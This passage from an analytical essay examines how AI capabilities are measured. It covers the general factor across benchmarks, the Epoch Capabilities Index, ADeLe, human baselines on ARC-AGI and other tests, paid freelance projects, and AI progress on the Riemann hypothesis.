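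In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) got a similar result with a different sample. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. They concluded that many benchmarks measure much the same thing, and they adapted three psychological tests to measure something different. One was Raven's matrices, which involves working out the missing picture in a three-by-three grid. Scores on the picture version correlated at only 0.09 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. This correlation is based on no more than ten models, so the true one could be much higher, but it suggests that the general factor is strong partly because of which benchmarks were chosen.

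Epoch AI compared how benchmarks in the same subject and in different subjects rank models. The median correlation between rankings was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same subject and 0.68 for benchmarks in different subjects, such as mathematics and coding. Squaring these figures means that one ranking accounts for 62% of the variation in another within a subject and 46% across subjects. Subject matter makes some difference, though less than one might expect. A few of the correlations may be unreliable because Epoch AI included pairs of benchmarks with as few as five models in common.

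Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covered a broader range of benchmarks, from graduate-level science to video games and office work, and found a weaker general factor, which accounted for about half the variance. It also found a second, much smaller dimension of borderline significance. Models high on this dimension did well at working independently with computers and relatively badly at vision and advanced mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the five highest models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The five lowest were all OpenAI models.

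### Whether the general factor has weakened

All these samples pool models from different dates. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, instead grouped models by period and calculated a general factor for each period. The benchmarks were MMLU, GSM8K, the competition problems in MATH, and HumanEval, Chen and colleagues' set of 164 programming problems.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of the general factor |
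|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

According to Krakauer, all abilities improved together in 2023 because every laboratory was training larger networks on more text. Laboratories then began to specialise. The last period starts with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through long chains of steps before answering. These models gained most in difficult mathematics and science.

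The 64% is weak evidence for this story. Scores for four models on four unrelated tests would typically produce a "general factor" of roughly 60%, because so few points nearly always line up in some direction. Krakauer says that four models are too few to confirm a second dimension. He gets firmer evidence by adding a fifth benchmark, the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond. On these five, the general factor fell from 92% in the year to March 2024 to 77% in the following six months, with seven models in each period. But reasoning models can't have caused this drop, because it came before them.

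Even a real drop in the percentage need not mean that abilities have become less closely related. Suppose each score is the sum of a model's general level and test-specific variation with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the models' general levels have a standard deviation of 10 points, two tests will correlate at 10²/(10² + 3²) = 0.92. If the models become more alike and that standard deviation falls to 3 points, the correlation drops to 0.50. On four tests, the general factor's share of the variance would fall from 94% to about 63%. Something like this may well have happened, because the best models were by then approaching full marks on several of these benchmarks, which left little room for their scores to differ.

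### What could make scores rise together

Krakauer borrows psychology's distinction between *g* as a statistical regularity and *g* as a cause. The regularity is that test scores correlate and one number summarises them fairly well. The causal claim is that something in the test-taker, such as an efficient brain, produces good scores on all the tests. Psychologists have argued about the causal claim for a century while largely agreeing on the regularity. Language models raise the same problem, and their scores could rise together for several reasons other than a single underlying ability.

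The simplest confounder is release date. A model from 2025 beats a model from 2020 at almost everything, so any sample that includes both will show high correlations between benchmarks. Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed only how far each model lay above or below it. Among 19 models with scores on all five benchmarks, this reduced the general factor's share of the variance from 90% to 77%, so progress over time explains only part of the general factor.

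Model size is harder to rule out as an explanation. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-bench tasks such as spotting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. One factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared, and models with more weights tended to score higher on it. Kearns argues that both this factor and the "general ability" of Ilić and Gignac are stand-ins for size.

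There are two problems with this. When Kearns also subtracted from each score the part predicted by the model's size, the average correlation fell only from 0.64 to 0.48, still about as high as in people. The dominant factor did split into several in Kearns's preferred statistical model, which included size and assumed that scores follow an S-shaped curve. But it split in almost the same way in a version that kept the curve and left out size, so the curve seems to have caused the split.

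The other problem is that it is unclear whether the effect of size should be removed. If the scaling hypothesis is right, enlarging a network raises its abilities together, so one would expect a general factor that tracks size. Removing the effect of size makes sense for finding out what else models have in common, but much less sense for finding out whether scale brings breadth. Even if the effect is left in, the correlation alone can't show that size is the cause, since developers with larger networks usually have more training text, more money and more experienced staff. Among the models that Ilić and Gignac studied, the number of weights correlated at 0.54 with the general factor, and most of the gain came below about 10 billion weights.

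A general factor could also appear without any general ability. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out that tests will correlate if they draw on overlapping sets of small, independent abilities. Suppose there are thousands of these abilities, and each of five tests draws on a random 68% of them. Any two tests will then correlate at 0.68, and a general factor will account for 74% of the variance, as in the worked example. This explanation is attractive for language models because their knowledge may consist of many separate pieces, as Michaud and colleagues propose. Models from different laboratories are also likely to pick up many of the same pieces, because they train on much of the same web text.

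Abilities could also rise together because developers want to improve all of them. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, with a "contingent" one, in which every ability takes separate work and developers do all of it because customers expect it. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both. Developers know which benchmarks matter to buyers, and a company that can afford to collect special training data for coding can usually afford it for mathematics as well.

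Epoch AI counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and computer work and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Laboratories' heavy spending on specialised training data points the same way. Neither observation is decisive, since training on one kind of task could still help with others. Epoch AI suggests trying an unusual benchmark that no developer has prepared for and checking whether its scores follow the general factor. The picture puzzles of Haznitrama and colleagues come close to such a test, and scores on them did not follow the general factor. But it is hard to say which tasks are unusual for a model, because nobody outside the laboratories knows what it was trained on.

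To explain why some benchmarks go together, Krakauer subtracts the general factor and examines the correlations that remain. He argues that if the same benchmarks group together in every period, the grouping probably reflects how the networks work, whereas groups that change reflect which models were on the market at the time. He concludes that the evidence is mixed. After the subtraction, competition mathematics and graduate science correlated at 0.92 in the period to March 2024, but at only 0.13 in the next period. School arithmetic and graduate science were strongly negatively correlated in both periods, at −0.74 and −0.77.

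Subtracting the general factor itself creates negative correlations, so they don't support Krakauer's further conclusion that models gain one skill at the expense of another. The five benchmarks count almost equally in the general factor, so removing it leaves each model's scores as differences from its own average. These differences add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above its average on some tests must be below it on others. With five tests, this forces the average correlation to about −0.25, close to Krakauer's figure of −0.24 for the full sample.

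The samples provide less evidence than their size suggests. Statistical tests usually treat each model as independent, but many models on Hugging Face are adapted from the same few base models, so 591 models may provide only as much information as a much smaller number of independent ones. Companies may also release only the models that did well in their own trials, as Kearns points out.

The evidence that abilities rise together looks solid for written tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, because the pattern appears in very different kinds of samples. The causal claim is much less secure. More correlations won't settle it, since they would look similar whether the link between abilities is deep or contingent. Training a model on one skill and seeing which others improve would be a better test.

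### One scale for many benchmarks

The regularity is useful whatever its cause. Individual benchmarks wear out quickly: a weak model and a very weak one both score near zero, and a few years later all the good models score near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by joining many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI assumes that each model has a single capability C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope s, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. Leaving aside the marks a model could get by guessing, its expected score is

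1/(1 + e^(−s(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2. A model with a capability of 130 would score 12%, and a model at 150 would score 88%. On a harder benchmark, with a difficulty of 170 and the same slope, the model at 150 would score 2% and the model at 130 almost nothing. The harder benchmark would therefore barely separate these two models, but it will be useful for comparing later, more capable ones.

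A program finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit the published scores, so nobody has to decide in advance which benchmarks are hard. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models link their benchmarks. The first version combined about 40 benchmarks and 200 models. A model needs at least four scores to get a capability estimate.

Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The scores are unrelated to IQ, and only the differences between them are meaningful. A ten-point gain is supposed to represent the same progress anywhere on the scale.

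The index also assumes that a general factor exists. Epoch AI admits that a single number oversimplifies a model's abilities, though the benchmark scores that the index predicts are mostly close to the real ones. A specialised model can get a low value even if it is excellent in its own field. To show some of this variation, Epoch AI publishes separate values for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall has the mathematics scores expected of a generally stronger model. The index can also overrate a model that its developer has tuned to particular benchmarks.

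### Rating what each task demands

ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels") uses separate ratings for 18 abilities instead of a single number. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced it in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (*Nature*, 2026). A language model follows written guidelines to rate, from 0 to 5, how much each question demands of each ability, such as attention, quantitative reasoning or specialist knowledge. A simple sum gets a low rating for quantitative reasoning and an Olympiad proof gets a high one. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), the collection has 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, which makes almost 290,000 ratings.

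The researchers measure a model's ability on each of the 18 scales by finding the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model answers 96% of questions correctly at level 1, 85% at level 2, 62% at level 3, 38% at level 4 and 12% at level 5. Its success rate passes 50% midway between levels 3 and 4, so its ability is about 3.5. This gives each model a profile of 18 numbers.

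A profile avoids one of the main weaknesses of factor analysis, which is that a general factor depends on which models are in the sample. Adding some older or smaller models can strengthen the factor. Zhou and colleagues can calculate a profile from a single model's answers, so it doesn't depend on the other models. However, they had to choose the 18 abilities themselves, and the whole method depends on a language model's ratings. Questions that demand a lot of reasoning often demand a lot of knowledge too, so the 18 numbers may be less independent than they look.

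The main evidence that the ratings capture something real is that they help predict results. Given the demands of a question that a model has not yet tried, the method forecasts whether the model will answer correctly. *ADeLe*, a summary by Microsoft's research division, reports an accuracy of about 88% for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, including on unfamiliar tasks. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly, always predicting success would be right 80% of the time. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared their forecasts with those of programs that learned from the text of the questions without demand ratings. The forecasts based on demand ratings were more accurate, especially on new tasks and new benchmarks.

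The 15 models in the study have uneven ability profiles. Newer models are generally stronger than older ones, but not on every ability. Knowledge depends heavily on a model's size, while training for reasoning improves logic, abstraction and, less predictably, the ability to work out what other people think and want. Microsoft also reports that a model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" benchmark and below 15% on another, because the two require very different amounts of reasoning.

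Profiles like these could be used to calculate a version of B(L), the share of tasks on which a system reaches level L, by counting the 18 abilities instead of tasks. A model might reach level 2 on all of them, level 3 on most and level 5 on none. However, these levels measure how demanding a question is, not what proportion of people could answer it.

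## Tests that compare models with people

To find out whether a model is as good as an average adult or an expert, researchers need to give the model and people the same tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index can't represent people's results well, because a single scale ranks all test-takers in one order. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract picture puzzles and hardly better than chance on graduate science questions, while many models do the opposite. Any position on the scale for an average person would therefore misrepresent their ability on one of these tests.

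### Human tiers on four scales

In August and September 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, replaced the single scale with four. Each test-taker, whether a model or a group of people, has four abilities, θ1 to θ4. Each benchmark has a difficulty d, a score g that guessing alone would earn (0.25 on a four-option exam), and four weights, a1 to a4, for how much each ability counts. The expected score is

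g + (1 − g)/(1 + e^(−(a1θ1 + a2θ2 + a3θ3 + a4θ4 − d))).

Suppose a person has an ability of 1 at puzzles and −1 at science, and a model has the reverse. On a benchmark that depends only on puzzle ability, with a weight of 2, d = 0 and no guessing, the person scores 88% and the model 12%. On the equivalent science benchmark, the scores are reversed.

The lab placed nine tiers of people on these scales alongside the models. The tiers run from the average person, through the "skilled generalist" (roughly, an educated person working outside their own field), to domain experts, top performers and committees of experts.

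| Scale | Typical benchmarks | Best models in late August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate science, hazardous chemistry and biology | Above every human tier |
| Agentic capabilities | Long computer tasks, including the paid freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index | About level with the skilled generalist |
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract picture puzzles | Probably above the average person, below experts |
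| Legacy question answering | Older tests of reading and common sense | Unclear, since the latest models have not taken them |

The lab attributes the models' lead in science to benchmarks that mostly reward recall across a whole field, which no individual can match. On GPQA Diamond, the best model scored 94.6%, against 81.2% for people with doctorates in the right field, and on a set of questions about hazardous chemistry it scored 80.9%, against 43.3%. Every model since 2023 beats all the human tiers on this scale, even though the 2023 models were not better scientists than human experts.

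The positions of the human tiers are much less certain than they look in the table. Only 6% of the lab's table of scores is filled in, and the average test-taker has about six results. Many combinations of abilities and weights fit so little data equally well, and repeated runs of the program gave different sets of four scales. The runs produced matching scales only after the lab added two assumptions: that higher human tiers are at least as good as lower ones at everything, and that new models usually improve on older ones in the same family. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human tiers differently. In those runs, models were about to pass every tier on computer tasks but were still below the average person on puzzles.

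The claim that experts still lead on puzzles depends heavily on the first assumption. The lab's list has no abstract puzzle test scores for domain experts. They rank high on that scale because the lab made the seemingly reasonable guess that they would do at least as well as skilled generalists, who scored 98% on one such test. The case for having several scales is stronger, because the four-scale version is far better than the single scale at predicting scores that weren't used to fit it.

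### A definition of AGI based on human ability tests

The lab derived its four scales from benchmark results. *A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, instead starts from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed from about a century of factor analyses. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities and many narrower ones. The paper defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities, weighted them equally and adapted tests that psychologists use on people. The tests include retelling a story after a delay, saying which of two notes is higher and reacting quickly to a signal.

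| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but zero for storing memories, because it retained nothing from one conversation to the next. Developers work around this by putting everything relevant into a very long prompt or letting the model search for it. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they will fail on jobs that need weeks of accumulated experience.

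The total depends on giving the ten abilities equal weight. Without vision, hearing and speed, GPT-5 would score 44 points out of 70, or 63%, and GPT-4 would score 34%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable and recommend publishing the full profile alongside the total. Full marks are also a higher standard than their definition implies, because they require mastery of every ability on the list, which few well-educated adults have.

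A more basic objection is that categories from human psychology may not fit machines. Reddy (2025), in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, likens using them to evaluate models to judging a river's athleticism by its speed. People can hold only about seven items in mind, so asking them to repeat a list of digits tests their memory. A language model has the whole list in its prompt, so the same task may reveal very little. Reddy also points out that strict marking can fail a model for answering "The capital of France is Paris" when the answer key has only "Paris".

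Better marking would fix the second problem. The first is serious, but Reddy's measurements don't help to settle it, because the paper reports both near-zero and perfect accuracy on the same knowledge questions. A correct retelling shows that a model can retell that story, whatever psychologists call the ability, but a tester can't assume from it that the model will also manage other tasks that need a good memory. Decades of correlations support that kind of inference in people, but researchers have to check it afresh for models, as Zhou and colleagues did when they used ADeLe's demand ratings to predict answers to new questions.

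### ARC-AGI and learning something new

François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI) in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns rather than how much it already knows. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require no language or school knowledge, only basic ideas such as objects and symmetry.

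The history of the test fits poorly with the simplest form of the scaling hypothesis. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, base models grew enormously between 2019 and 2024 without doing well on the first version, and the latest base models still do poorly. Scores rose sharply with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering. Partial success does not require a large network either. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a network with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for the second version.

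That second version, from March 2025, has harder puzzles, which take people about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds. The winning entry in the foundation's annual contest scored 24% in 2025 and 91.25% in 2026.

Practice may explain part of this progress. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's written reasoning referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6. ARC-AGI uses these codes, but the prompt didn't mention them, so the model had probably trained on a good deal of ARC-AGI material. A developer can also have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the correct ones. After that, few of the test puzzles would be really new to the model.

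The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of 135 small games without instructions. Players see a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and must work out what a handful of controls do and what counts as winning. The foundation's designers tried to make each game different from the others and from existing video games. Scores depend on how many actions a player uses on each level relative to a human baseline, and matching that baseline on every level earns 100%.

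The best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March. By July the best verified score was 7.78%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The table shows later results, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* for September and Faisal for December.

| Model | Standard set-up | With the provider's memory features |
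|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | not reported |

In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The memory features also preserve its hidden reasoning between moves and condense the older parts of a long conversation. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of one game with these features on, when no leading model had got past the first level in the official set-up. Zeng and colleagues reached about 99% on the public games with older models, without changing their weights, by having them write each game's rules as a program and test it against what happened. Much of the models' apparent inability to learn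 new games was therefore a problem with keeping track of them.

With the memory features, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure even after models could finish the games. ARC Prize doesn't consider Astra an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. A fourth version of the test, due in early 2027, will measure whether systems can come up with new ideas. The Policy Lab forecast that models would reach expert level on abstract puzzles in spring 2027. Astra's result makes that forecast look cautious, although the two are based on different tests.

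### What a human score measures

The foundation describes ARC-AGI-3 as 100% solvable by people, which refers to the share of games people could finish, not their average score. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, about ten people tried each game and at least two had to finish it. The foundation revised or dropped games that were too hard, so the remaining games were bound to reach 100%. The foundation also lists every attempt at the 25 public games, and only 145 of the 342 attempts (42%) got to the end.

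A puzzle can pass this filter even if most people can't solve it. If 30% of people can solve a puzzle and ten of them try, the chance that at least two succeed is

1 − 0.7^10 − 10 × 0.3 × 0.7^9 ≈ 0.85.

The result is similar to pass@k, except that the attempts come from different people, so it makes little sense to compare it with a model's score on a single attempt.

The same confusion affected the second version, whose leaderboard listed a human score of 100%. The blog post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* calculates from the foundation's figures that about 4.8 people solved each of the puzzles used for ranking models, out of nine or ten who tried. The average person therefore solved about half of them, and models passed that level well before they came near 100%. *ARCANA* (2026), which introduces another set of grid puzzles, reports both kinds of figure. Its 80 undergraduates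 solved 69% of the puzzles on average, but 96% of the puzzles were solved by at least two students. The average drops to 58% if typing mistakes are counted as errors.

The baseline for counting actions in ARC-AGI-3 errs in the other direction, because it is the median among players who completed the level and leaves out everyone who got stuck. On the hardest public game, only two of 14 people finished. GPT-6 Astra was therefore compared with the more successful players, and a comparison with everyone who tried would favour it even more.

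Pay and time also affect the result. The foundation tested members of the public in San Francisco in 90-minute sessions and paid them about $130, plus $5 for each game they finished. According to *VISTA* (2026), each game had a soft limit of 20 minutes and a hard limit of 30. Under these rules, the best way to earn money is to give up quickly on anything difficult. The post about ARC-AGI-2 makes the same point about the similar scheme used there. Some of the people who failed might have succeeded with another hour or a larger bonus. Each person also had only one attempt at each game. The results show how quickly ordinary people learn an unfamiliar game, but not how well they would play after a week's practice.

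On other benchmarks the human score may come from a handful of people, or from one. These examples are from the Policy Lab's list.

| Benchmark | Human score | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 40% | One computer science doctoral student who did not especially like mathematics |
| MATH, hardest level | 90% | One winner of three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad |
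| MMLU | 34.5% | Online crowd workers |
| MMLU | 89.8% | An estimate from the 95th percentile of exam results |
| VPCT (simple physics in pictures) | 99.9% | Three volunteers |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 35% | Combined answers of teams totalling 40 strong undergraduates and specialists, with four and a half hours and internet access |

A model that scores 70% on MMLU does twice as well as the crowd workers but far worse than the top students. A human baseline can show that certain kinds of people could do a task under certain conditions and, if enough of them took part, how common that ability is among them. It can't show how the average adult would do unless the sample resembles average adults, and it is weak evidence of the best that people could do with training. Even with the right sample, the model and the people need to be tested under comparable conditions.

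### Very easy questions

Human baselines matter less when nearly everyone can do the task. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions of this kind, collected at Google. One question shows a photograph of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions form 136 families of four close variants.

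The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. If all four related questions in a family had to succeed, their average fell to 85.8%. Errors compound across the four questions as they do across the steps of a long sum. At 97% per question, with independent errors, the chance of four correct answers in a row is

0.97^4 ≈ 0.885.

So the fall to 85.8% is about what ordinary slips would produce, without any special weakness. The chance of answering 20 questions in a row correctly would be only 54%. To raise that to 99%, the model would have to answer each question correctly 99.95% of the time.

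The best five models succeeded at least once in four attempts in every task family, so they had the capability to do every kind of task in the exam, but their performance was inconsistent. Weaker models were much less consistent. Across all 18 models, the gap between the rate of succeeding at least once and the rate of succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

The exam probably makes models look less reliable than they are on everyday easy questions. Kelly and colleagues started each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four attempts, and they preferred questions on which a failure would seem absurd. A random sample of simple requests would contain fewer such questions. Still, people who rely on a model can't choose which simple requests come up, so they may run into some of these failures.

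Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the remaining wrong answers. Giving models more time to reason helps far less with visual perception than with text and symbols. Extra reasoning can correct an arithmetic mistake, but it probably can't recover a detail the model missed in the picture.

### Why abilities are uneven

A system that can prove theorems may still miscount mugs. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, reproduced this kind of unevenness in a network small enough to understand. The task was the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four frame until they are in order. Bhatia generated a million random boards, solved them with a standard program, and wrote each board and its solution as a string of tokens. The network, which was of the same type as GPT, then learned to predict the next token, which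 meant predicting the next move.

The network solved 99.9% of new random boards, and in 2,996 of 3,000 tests it played exactly the same moves as the program. It can't have memorised the answers, since the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible boards. But when Bhatia gave it a board one move from completion, it made a few moves, tried to slide a tile that could not move, and lost. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only needed to stop. It assigned its first wrong moves a probability above 97%.

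The training examples explain this. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random boards will most likely include none. Such easy boards do occur at the end of every solution, and the network nearly always played those last moves correctly. But there they follow a long series of earlier moves, whereas Bhatia's test started with the easy board. This difference would not matter to a person who understood the puzzle. The network had learned what usually follows a well-scrambled board, which is enough to solve almost every board except the ones people find easiest.

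This supports the idea from nost and from the quanta hypothesis that networks learn what is common in their training data, whether or not people find it easy. It may also explain the mugs, since the web has plenty of photographs of coffee, but people seldom write down how many of the cups are steaming. The example is limited because Bhatia's network only imitated one program on one puzzle. Large models learn from far more varied material, and later reinforcement learning can reward them for solving problems in ways that no example showed.

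That later training may also create unevenness. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, reasoning models do well in a field if the base model knows enough about it and a program can check the answers. Mathematics and programming meet both conditions, and models are strongest there. No program can check answers in interior design, for example. The foundation concludes that models are still tied to the tasks they trained on and that calling them "jagged" misses this. It holds that people's reasoning doesn't depend on knowledge of a field in this way.

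The later results on the foundation's own games make that conclusion harder to accept in full. The foundation designed the games to be unfamiliar, but within six months of their release a model was learning them in fewer moves than the typical successful player. Training on other games could have helped, since a program can check whether a player has won. But a system that can apply what it learned to games with new rules is less closely tied to its training tasks than Bhatia's network was to scrambled boards.

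Some unevenness also comes from the set-up around a model. Gemini 4 Argon's score on these games nearly doubled when it had its provider's memory features. A profile that listed weak learning as a fixed property of the model would have understated its abilities.

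## Real work and open research problems

Exam questions and games have an answer or a winning position that the testers know in advance, but most paid work doesn't. A client who orders a video advertisement wants it to look good, open properly and follow the brief, and many different videos would do. Open research problems have no known answer yet. Both kinds of work are closer than any exam to what people usually mean by human ability, but they are harder to score.

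### Paid freelance projects

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, including architectural drawings, product animations, computer games and data dashboards. The average project had taken nearly 29 hours. An AI agent gets the same brief and files. Three people then compare its work with the freelancer's, and the agent gets no credit unless most of them judge that a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good.

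In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six. Nearly half of the agents' submissions were of poor quality, such as drawings made from basic shapes. More than a third were incomplete, such as an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Other submissions contained corrupt or empty files, or showed a house whose appearance changed from one picture to the next.

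Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported that the model scored 41.3%, or about 100 of the 240 projects. The other models it was compared with scored between 17.9% and 21.3%. With this many projects, chance could easily shift a score by six points, but it can't explain a 20-point lead. Some of the lead may come from using more computation, since Anthropic ran Fable 5.2 at a "high effort" setting.

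All-or-nothing marking exaggerates the jump from 2.5% to 41.3%, as it does with multi-step arithmetic. If every project had 15 independent requirements, an agent would succeed on about 2.5% of projects if it met each requirement 78% of the time, and on about 40% if it met each one 94% of the time.

Even if an agent gets 41.3% of projects right, someone has to find out which ones. A client can check a finished game by playing it, but checking an architectural plan may take an architect. The index also leaves out work that requires talking to the client along the way or cooperating with a team, so it covers only part of what freelancers do, and less of what employees do.

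The scoring method can also change which model ranks first. Anthropic lists two scores for AA-Briefcase, another test of office work. Fable 5.2 met 66.1% of the items on the graders' checklist, more than any other model listed. On an Elo scale, which ranks models by head-to-head comparisons, it scored 1785, slightly behind a model that scored 1800 but met 61.2% of the items. The model that meets the most checklist items doesn't always produce the work that people or programs prefer, though the two measures are evidently related.

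### Epoch AI's own work

Hong's November 2026 study tested six models on Epoch AI's own tasks, with people grading the results. None of the models met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

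Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on Epoch AI's tasks but passed none of them, because it fell somewhat short on each. It passed about two in five of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Much of the difference is probably due to the standards applied. An agent on the Remote Labor Index has to match what one freelancer delivered to one client, and some freelancers deliver mediocre work. Epoch AI's graders had their own colleagues' work in mind, and they know their subject far better than most clients know theirs. They may also prefer work in the style they are used to.

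The failures were also different by November 2026, and corrupt files were seldom the problem. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempt and had difficulty picking out which findings mattered. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which limits how much repeated attempts can help. If a model writes ten reports and chooses the best one itself, the choice depends on the same biased judgement.

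### A simulated humanoid

Theories that tie a model's abilities to its training text predict that the model will be weak at skills people seldom put into words. Moving a body is perhaps the clearest example, since hardly anyone writes down how far they bend their knees to pick up a box. In November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes.

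That is a surprisingly good result for a program descended from a text predictor, but the average doesn't show how the successes were spread across tasks. A model that always completed six of ten tasks and never completed the other four would score about 60. So would a model that completed each task six times in ten, but only the first model could be relied on for any of them.

Anthropic's comparison includes a separate simulated robotics test, RoboDojo Sim, on which Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% and the other models scored between 27.6% and 39.4%. Both tests took place in simulation, where models don't have to deal with the slipping grips and worn joints of a real robot. The results are good evidence that language models' abilities extend beyond text, but weaker evidence of how well the same models would control a real robot in a place like a kitchen.

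### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied a function, now called the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) govern how the prime numbers are distributed. He thought it very probable that all the zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line, the *critical line*. He tried briefly to prove this and gave up. Proving it became the most famous open problem in mathematics, with a million-dollar prize.

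Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, states the hypothesis in an equivalent form, in terms of counting primes. If each whole number x above 1 were prime with probability 1/ln(x), we would expect about 78,627 primes up to a million. The actual number is 78,498. The hypothesis is that, for every n, the error in this estimate of the number of primes up to n is at most about √n, apart from slowly growing factors. For n = 1,000,000, √n is 1,000 and the error is 129.

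AI systems came closer to proving the Riemann hypothesis in stages. In August 2026, Anthropic asked an unreleased research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at it. Claude failed, but it proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the critical line, up from the previous best of 41.6%. In October, an AI proof established that no zero lies more than 3/8 away from the line. This limits the error in estimating the number of primes up to n to about n^(7/8). For n = 10^24, that is 10^21, while the full hypothesis would limit the error to about 10^12. Human experts were able to understand the October proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

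On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, and of a more general version of it, that he had produced with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account of who did what. The proof builds on Sergei Stepanov's argument for a version of the problem in which polynomials replace whole numbers. That argument needs a function that vanishes many times over at the same point, and there is no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge had seen two ideas work together in a simplified setting, and he steered Claude to the right setting for the real problem.

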